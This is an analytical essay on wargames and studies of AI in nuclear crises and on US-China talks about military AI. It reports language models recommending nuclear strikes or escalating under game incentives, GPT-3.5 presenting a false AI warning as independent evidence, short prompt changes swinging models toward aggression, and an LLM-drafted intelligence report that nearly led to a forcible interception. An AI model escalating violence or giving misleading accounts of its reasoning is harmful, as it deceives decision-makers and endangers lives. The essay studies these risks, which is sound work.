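*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a game in which GPT-4 was more cautious than the human players. George Mason University held the game in December 2023, using a scenario adapted from a Stanford wargame about Taiwan. A human council and a council played by GPT-4 each faced the same team of Americans playing China. The human council threatened force, used offensive cyber operations and escorted ships through a Chinese blockade. The GPT-4 council preferred diplomacy and defensive measures, though it signalled late in the game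 that it might escalate. The China team backed down against the human council but attacked two Taiwanese island groups when playing against GPT-4.

One game against each council is not enough to show that GPT-4's caution invited the attack. The organisers also did not fully separate the China team from the human council's discussions, so the team may have understood that council much better than the other one. The human council had decided not to defend the islands by force.

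The game is more informative about what a model might add as an adviser. GPT-4 proposed evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a public communications strategy that the human council had not considered. The human players said afterwards that they would probably have considered, and often adopted, such ideas if staff or an AI assistant had raised them. GPT-4 also left parts of some questions unanswered. A scripted adviser that always gives one clear estimate would not reproduce the useful suggestions or the incomplete answers.

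The versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the comparison date from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, and developers have since replaced the models in Payne's tournament too. Newer models may well hold better discussions and make different choices.

### Language models given a false warning

Tao's experiment also tested how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 respond to another machine's advice, using them in place of the human participants for ten runs in each condition. In the final scenario, where the indicators looked low-risk, neither model launched without AI advice. When the AI had given four accurate assessments and then the false warning, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. The increase for GPT-3.5 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but an increase as large as GPT-4's would arise by chance about 9 per cent of the time.

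People who received the same advice launched in 31 per cent of cases, so GPT-4 may have been no more easily misled than they were. GPT-3.5 also typically launched at a lower estimated risk of attack than people and GPT-4 did, about 54 per cent compared with 61 per cent.

In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 did not give the AI's warning as a reason but described the indicators themselves as high-risk. An officer who read that explanation would think a second system had found independent evidence of an attack, when it had probably repeated the first system's mistake. Tao therefore recommends running different assessment systems in parallel without feeding the output of one into another.

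### Whether the games invite escalation

Payne's rules awarded territory for escalation, and some of the scenarios strongly encouraged nuclear use. The first-strike scenario included the line "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". A model that escalates under those instructions may be playing the game well.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found some support for this objection. They had models play two nuclear powers in a border dispute, set their own aims and describe their moves freely. The crisis ended without war, even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and stress that they can't yet separate the effect of the objective from the models' own tendencies.

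A related criticism is that the Cold War setting primed the models. Payne replies that the models behaved very differently from one another in the same setting. When GPT-5.2 played itself, for example, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. This shows that the setting did not determine the outcome, but it could still have made every model more aggressive.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that the training text is partly responsible. Published work on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a war, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. This explanation is plausible. It is also compatible with the idea that objectives matter, since a model told to win could draw on that literature.

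The results for GPT-5.2 suggest that the set-up matters a great deal, because three studies used it:

- In Payne's games with deadlines, it reached the tactical level every time.
- Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, made it the adviser to a nuclear power whose rival could not retaliate. The prompt said that the leadership expected to win, and launching guaranteed victory. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the scenario and language.
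- Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked it and seven other models to recommend one of five responses to a crisis. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time.

Payne's figure covers whole games, so it would be higher than a per-turn figure even if the model behaved identically. But games with a deadline averaged 11 turns, and a model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in only about 20 per cent of games that long. The rest of the gap must have another cause, most likely the rules, the goals and the history of the crisis.

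Small changes to a model's instructions or settings can change what it recommends. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated an earlier wargame with one small model, Mistral 7B. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent, and making its output less random cut the score by 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. However, the experiment did not measure whether the calmer choices served the country's aims, and if a short instruction can make a model calmer, another could presumably make it more aggressive. In Touchent's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended an unnecessary strike in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the English prompt unchanged.

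### Many runs of one model

Eighty different teams of people would bring different experience and opinions to a game, but all 80 of GPT-4's games were played by a model with the same training. More runs give a more precise estimate of how GPT-4 behaves, including any bias, but do not make it a better stand-in for human leaders. Panda and Reddie similarly argue that games between models provide evidence about models and not about people.

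This is a strong objection to using the games to predict how human leaders would act. It matters less to an organiser who wants to know what an AI adviser might recommend, because they are measuring the model's own behaviour. Asking the same question repeatedly also shows how consistent the advice is. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times and got the same answer each time for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

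Testing several models also helps, because their recommendations can differ. Jensen and colleagues compared eight models in pairs and found significant differences in escalation choices for 27 of the 28 pairs. They collected about 380,000 responses, but the escalation results come from only 76 scenarios, all written by the same two experts. Collecting more responses would not correct any slant in the scenarios.

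### Models as leaders and as advisers

Payne's models made the decisions themselves, whereas governments say that humans will keep control over nuclear use. A model that plays an ambitious leader might give much more cautious advice to a real one. The low rates of recommended nuclear use in the benchmark fit this idea. But Touchent's models were also advisers, and several recommended a launch almost every time, so giving a model an advisory role evidently does not make it restrained.

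Advice can also influence a decision without recommending a launch. In CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, Jensen and Atalan argue that models can shape which responses leaders consider acceptable. The benchmark gives some reason for concern, because the models recommended threatening nuclear use in 8 to 22 per cent of escalation responses. The commentary, written before a May 2026 summit, reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek recommended nuclear use more than 10 per cent of the time, but the benchmark paper from August puts every model below 2 per cent. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of responses when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, a gap that might reflect real differences in strategy.

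Tao's scripted recommendation of a pre-emptive nuclear strike looks unusually extreme compared with these results, though the benchmark did not test Tao's scenario. A more typical adviser might suggest a threat, offer several alternatives and give a different answer when asked again.

### Testing live advice on human players

An exercise with a live model would show how people question its advice, which a scripted one could hardly do. The organisers would need to keep the model version, instructions, language and reference documents constant, and record every exchange. Jensen and colleagues warn that a system configured for government use may behave differently from the basic model, so the test should use the configuration that officials would have.

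Before the exercise, the organisers should run the scenario many times to learn how often the model gives each kind of advice. If it recommends a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of runs and nuclear use in 2 per cent, then among 50 teams with a live model, about ten would be advised to make a nuclear threat and one to use nuclear weapons. The organisers would need about 250 teams for 50 to be advised to make a threat.

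A cheaper design would use real model answers recorded in advance. The organisers could show the rare but dangerous answers to more teams than would normally see them, then let the live model answer follow-up questions. The live model might contradict the recorded answer, but players could face the same problem with a real system, so the organisers should record how players handle it.

A live test, like a test of scripted advice, would need teams with no adviser or a human adviser, a mix of real attacks and false alarms, and players' estimates of the chance of attack before and after the advice. Experts should also answer the same questions without the model. Jensen and colleagues call for this human baseline and note that it would require many experts, because experts often disagree sharply.

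## Exercises with participants from rival states

The exercises described so far drew their players mainly from the United States and friendly countries. When a scenario needed a rival, the organisers usually scripted its moves or had experts from their own side play it. Neither method shows how people from the rival state would react to a warning from an AI system.

Organisers have tried to fill this gap in several ways. The easiest is role-play within one country, in which Americans, for example, act as Chinese leaders. In scenario discussions, experts from both states discuss a hypothetical incident without making decisions. In joint play, people from both states take roles in the same game and make decisions. Scenario discussions and joint play mostly happen in Track 2 meetings, which are unofficial talks between experts from different states. Track 1.5 meetings also include officials,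 and Track 1 is formal diplomacy.

### Americans playing Chinese leaders

In autumn 2025 the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, held a wargame in Washington for political staffers and China specialists. Keating (2026) took part and describes it in a Vox article, *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. Participants played vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, and had to advise President Xi Jinping.

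In the scenario, the United States announces a missile package for Taiwan, China responds with large military exercises, and an American aircraft carrier arrives with Australian and Japanese forces. After a Chinese militia boat fires on a US helicopter, the Chinese naval commander asks to switch on a new AI system that coordinates the defences of every ship in the area. The system can tell friend from foe and fire faster than any human could decide to. It has reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests but has never been used in combat.

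Keating's group switched the system on but required a human order before it could fire. A few days later in the scenario, the system malfunctioned and fired on a US vessel, killing American troops. US ships began patrolling with Taiwan's navy, and Chinese intelligence reported that Washington was close to a formal alliance with the island.

According to Keating, every group in the game kept the human-in-the-loop setting, however bad the crisis became. Keating's group still had a malfunction, because it was written into the script. Keating does not say whether the system fired without an order or a person approved a mistaken target. These failures require different fixes, and players who don't know which one occurred can't learn much about whether keeping a human in the loop was a good precaution.

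The 95 per cent figure is also less informative to players than it seems. If it means that the system identifies 95 per cent of contacts correctly, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 identifications is 64 per cent. In crowded waters, the system might make 20 identifications within minutes.

The game nearly reverses the roles in one that Lamparth and colleagues used to compare experts with language models, in which the experts advised the US president and an American AI weapon caused Chinese casualties. Comparing the two games could show whether Americans behave differently when they play China, but not whether they behave like Chinese leaders.

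### Projecting one's own reasoning onto a rival

Projection is the assumption that a rival weighs evidence and consequences as you would. Knowing a lot about the rival reduces projection but does not remove it, because players still tend to fill gaps in their knowledge with their own judgement.

The earlier rule for acting on a warning shows how much it could matter who plays the Chinese leaders. If Chinese leaders thought that missing a real attack would be nine times as bad as responding to a false one, they would act once the chance of attack exceeded 10 per cent. American players in the same role who considered the two mistakes equally bad would wait until it exceeded 50 per cent. If a warning implied a 30 per cent chance, the players would hold back when the real leaders would attack.

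Players can also portray the rival as too aggressive, for instance by taking its propaganda at face value. Some participants in the European Leadership Network's workshop assumed that any conciliatory gesture from the other side was a trick. Americans also played China in the George Mason University simulation that Jaffer and Jones described, so it has the same weakness.

Americans and Chinese who have met to discuss military AI report differences that a role-player would probably not have invented. Shanahan, the retired general who doubted that any state meant to put AI directly into nuclear command, joined one series of Track 2 talks around 2020. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), he recalled that the two sides understood "lethal autonomous weapons" differently and misunderstood each other until they wrote their definitions down.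 Chinese participants in another series have been more sceptical that AI will soon match human thinking in general. That could affect a crisis because, as Schneider has argued, leaders' beliefs about AI's capabilities will influence which decisions they are willing to hand over to it.

Using Chinese players would not remove projection entirely. A professor in Beijing may know little about how the Central Military Commission argues in private and could fill the gaps with academic reasoning, just as an American would.

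### A role-play about a pilot's death

The talks that Shanahan joined included joint tabletop role-play. A former senior US official described one scenario to DefenseScoop, involving two fictional countries with names like Green-Land and Blue-Land. A weapon from one country hits the other's aircraft and kills the pilot. An algorithm's mistake caused the attack, and the first country's players have to convince the other side that it was unintentional.

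The participants quickly concluded that they would fail to convince the other side that there had been an accident. An official said that relations between the United States and China were too tense for either side to believe that explanation. A country could hope to prove an accident only if it had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and transparency.

A country's claim that it attacked by accident is more credible if it can produce convincing test records of a kind that both countries agreed in advance to keep. Suppose the country that was hit thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the attack was deliberate. A country that had an accident would say so 95 per cent of the time, but one that attacked on purpose might say the same 80 per cent of the time. The claim alone should therefore lower the estimate only to 46 per cent. If 60 per cent of countries that had a real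 accident could produce convincing records, compared with 10 per cent of those that were lying, such records would lower the estimate from 50 to 14 per cent.

The two sides argued about acceptable error rates. According to the US official, a Chinese official proposed a "75% safety level". When the astonished Americans asked whether a 25 per cent risk of an accident was acceptable, they were told that it might mean one dead American. The US official thought this may have been a joke, but called the exchange "pretty contentious". Nobody in the published account specifies what the 75 per cent referred to. A 25 per cent failure rate might be routine if it counted test runs with any recorded fault, but would be intolerable if it counted shots that went astray. A joint exercise on early warning would have the same difficulty with false-alarm rates.

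The US official said that the role-play showed the Chinese side, which had preferred to discuss broad principles, the need for detail. The group moved on to guidelines for testing and evaluation, including standards for investigating an accident. It included these standards because neither country would let the other's investigators in, and each would want to know that the faulty weapon stayed out of service until it was fixed. Before the meeting in Thailand in May 2024, the American participants discussed their plans with Pentagon officials.

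All of this comes from the American side, and the description of the role-play comes from one anonymous source. A Chinese participant might remember it differently, and perhaps say that the Americans were the ones who learned from it.

The scenario also did not involve nuclear warning. A pilot's death is public and governments can take days to argue about its cause, whereas a false missile warning may be visible only to the country whose system produced it. That country has minutes to respond and may never tell its rival. The exercise is still relevant to the moment after a mistake, when one nuclear power tells another that its machines did something it did not intend.

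### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution, a US think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held Track 2 talks on AI and national security since October 2019. They had completed 11 rounds by January 2025, when participants discussed the talks in a public Brookings webinar, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*.

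Schneider, who led the "Hacking Nuclear Stability" wargames and directs Hoover's wargaming programme, designed many of the scenarios. The first were simple hypotheticals, but even these included AI and the use of nuclear weapons, which the group, to Schneider's surprise, was willing to discuss. Later, when the group met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same team in a conventional war in which an AI-enabled mistake risked escalation. Schneider made sure the scenario did not reveal which country had made the mistake.

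Playing on mixed teams probably made it easier to speak freely. A Chinese expert who plays an unnamed country alongside two Americans can hardly be accused of revealing Chinese plans. But mixed teams cannot show how Chinese players would respond to an American move, because no American team plays against a Chinese one. If everyone knows from the start that the incident is an accident, the players also don't have to work out whether it was deliberate, which the players in the Green-Land role-play could not do.

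The Americans wrote some of the scenarios and the Chinese wrote others. Schneider found the differences revealing, because each side wrote about the dangers that worried it most. Someone designing a one-country role-play could use such scenarios to check whether their imagined rival worries about the same dangers as the real one, but the participants did not publish the scenarios or describe the differences.

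Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar who took part, said almost everyone stressed keeping a human in the loop. Lu thought AI could help by delivering good information quickly, but that the uncertainty it created could lead to escalation. None of the participants described a game about a false nuclear warning.

The dialogue's most concrete product is a glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024. Dong Ting of Tsinghua said that discussing a term such as "meaningful human control" let the working group's members see where their views of the risks differed. The members took encouragement from the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had produced a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions.

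Early on, each side also wrote memos about how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, considered them among its most useful exchanges. If a country thinks its rival doesn't understand the dangers, it expects the rival to skip safety work and so has a reason to skip its own. Players in BOUNDAR(ies) had the same fear about rivals' testing. Reading the other side's memo would weaken the case for skipping safety work, at least for the people who read it, but it would not show that the other side's military had acted on the advice.

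### How the talks relate to the Biden-Xi statement

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American delegation to the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, said the experts had already agreed on this aim and were proud that the leaders endorsed it.

The experts could have influenced the leaders, since the timing fits and former officials could brief their old colleagues. But the United States had already promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop, and the two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, so they might have agreed on the same statement without the experts. An account from an official who worked on the text would be much better evidence of the experts' influence than the participants' pride.

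A participant in the Thailand talks made a similar but more modest claim to DefenseScoop. The participant said AI probably would not have been on the list of results from the leaders' 2023 summit without Track 2 work, because officials needed to become comfortable with such a complicated subject before recommending it. Getting a subject onto an agenda is a more believable effect than determining what leaders say about it, but this participant also has an interest in the talks.

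### Fail-safe talks in Beijing

Meetings between the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and Chinese experts dealt more directly with nuclear command, but they were discussions, not exercises. NTI's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) summarises the second meeting, held in Beijing in October 2025 with the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network and the Chinese think tank Grandview Institution. "Fail-safe" refers to safeguards against unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use of a nuclear weapon.

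The participants agreed that fail-safe reviews, in which a government examines its own nuclear systems for such dangers, are valuable. The United States carried out reviews in 1990–92 and 2022–24. A review is politically easy because a state needs no treaty or verification and doesn't have to tell anyone what it finds, but a secret review can't reassure a rival much. The participants also suggested that the two countries could explore joint measures, some of which might give leaders more time to decide.

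AI was on the agenda only as one of several technologies that might create weaknesses in nuclear systems. The participants planned a third meeting for about October 2026 and wanted to raise the talks to Track 1.5. The Chinese side invited American experts to an arms control forum that China's defence ministry would host in Changsha in 2026. If officials join, a fail-safe review would be a natural subject for an exercise, because each side could examine a fictional country's warning system without discussing its own.

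### Official contacts up to autumn 2026

In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, said Track 2 talks were valuable but could not replace direct contact between governments. In spring 2026, the U.S. and Chinese governments were again considering whether to begin official talks on AI, according to OODA Loop's *U.S. and China Pursue Guardrails to Stop AI Rivalry*.

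In September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China announced that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The Americans used "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "artificial intelligence". Both governments expected the next round by the end of November.

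Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. According to Lawfare, the United States and China already have a leaders' hotline from 1998 and a military telephone link from 2008. The new channel will therefore add little unless officials know when to use it and what to say. Godek and Elmgren found in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that talks between the two countries on shared risks can last when they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides.

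Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This covers far more decisions than the 2024 statement about nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control" because it includes a technician who watches a system choose its own targets.

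### What "human control" would have to specify

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into working safeguards. Exercises need the same detail, because organisers can't test a commitment without knowing what would violate it.

In a response published with Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a Brookings article by members of both delegations, the Chinese scholar Sun Chenghao objects that people who are officially in control often do little more than give formal approval. Sun wants states to demonstrate that the control is real. For nuclear command, Sun would accept either a human "in the loop", whose approval the system needs before it acts, or a human "on the loop", who supervises and can stop it. If the person freezes, as Borger did in the Nuclear Biscuit, the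 first system does nothing, while the second goes ahead.

| What the promise should specify | How an exercise could test it |
|---|---|
| Which decisions it covers: only the launch order, or also warning assessments and alert levels | Let software raise the alert, then ask each team whether its rival has broken the promise |
| What happens if the person does not respond | Cut off the officer's communications and see what the system does |
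| What the person can see, and for how long | Give a wrong recommendation, with contrary sensor data available |
| What would convince the rival | Have each team list the records it would want, and ask the other team whether it would hand them over |

Scoring should focus on how often officers reject the AI's wrong recommendations. If they approve 95 per cent of correct recommendations and 90 per cent of wrong ones, they are in the loop every time but stop only one error in ten. Organisers would have to include enough wrong recommendations to measure this, and one per game is too few.

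Keating quotes Hersman, a leader of the On the Radar exercises, who defines the minimum for human control as a system that never exceeds the authority someone has given it. By that standard, a Chinese system that fired without an order in the Hoover game would have escaped human control. If a player had approved the shot, the system would have met the standard, even though the same people would have died. A useful definition therefore has to cover the quality of the person's decision as well as whether the system stays within its authority.

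*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an article in The Intercept, discusses a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command. In spring 2026 the analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Humans were involved at every stage, so the episode would apparently have satisfied the understanding that Bessent described.

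### What joint play could test

The incident channel would suit a joint exercise. One team would learn that its own AI system had made a mistake, while the other would see only the effects and then receive a message explaining them. The organisers would ask the second team, before and after the message, how likely it thinks an attack is. In some sessions the teams would exchange testing procedures beforehand, as Kahl proposes in the Brookings article. Kahl also wants the two governments to agree on ways to verify voices and texts in official channels, so the organisers should forge a few of the messages.

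Keating reports a scenario from the nonproliferation scholar Stephen Herzog that would bring nuclear warning into these exercises. The United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a conventionally armed intercontinental missile. The launch fails, and an AI battle-management system reassigns the strike to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. China's leaders then have seconds instead of minutes to judge whether the missile is nuclear. An exercise with American and Chinese players could test whether American reassurance would arrive in time and whether the Chinese players would believe it.

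Including players from rival states would be worth the trouble because these exercises measure trust between rivals. The CSIS games suggested that players may strike harder when they do not know how much a rival has automated, but the rival in those games was scripted and could not explain its actions or lie about them. Results from American and Chinese players might not apply to other rivals, such as India and Pakistan. Warning times between those two countries are much shorter, and Keating notes that misinformation flooded social media in both during their 2025 conflict.

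However, the players may not behave naturally. Chinese and American experts both have good reasons not to reveal at what point their governments would launch. They might act tougher than their governments to strengthen deterrence, or more cautiously to look responsible. When an audience member at the Brookings webinar asked how the two militaries' approaches to AI compared, nobody answered at first, and then Schneider said that no one in the dialogue could speak for either military. Using fictional countries helps with this, but it also lets players deny that their choices had anything to do with their own country.

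The former US official assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect intelligence on the Americans, and did not mind, because a report to Beijing would deliver the message faster. That attitude is sensible if the purpose is to communicate, but players may choose their moves for the rival government to read about, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the game as evidence.

Secrecy makes the results hard to check. The Brookings-Tsinghua group published nothing for its first few years, which Meserole credits with building trust, and neither series of talks has released the number of players or their moves. The games are also rare. Even if all 11 rounds of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had included the same game, five with an incident channel and six without, the comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about 1.7 standard deviations or more. Many participants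 attended repeatedly, which would weaken the comparison further.

Organisers could publish more while keeping the conversations private. Players could record their estimates anonymously before and after each message, and the two host institutions could release the combined estimates and the scenario a year later. Nobody would have to reveal a real threshold or defend a remark at home, and outsiders could at least see whether an explanation from the other side had changed anyone's mind.
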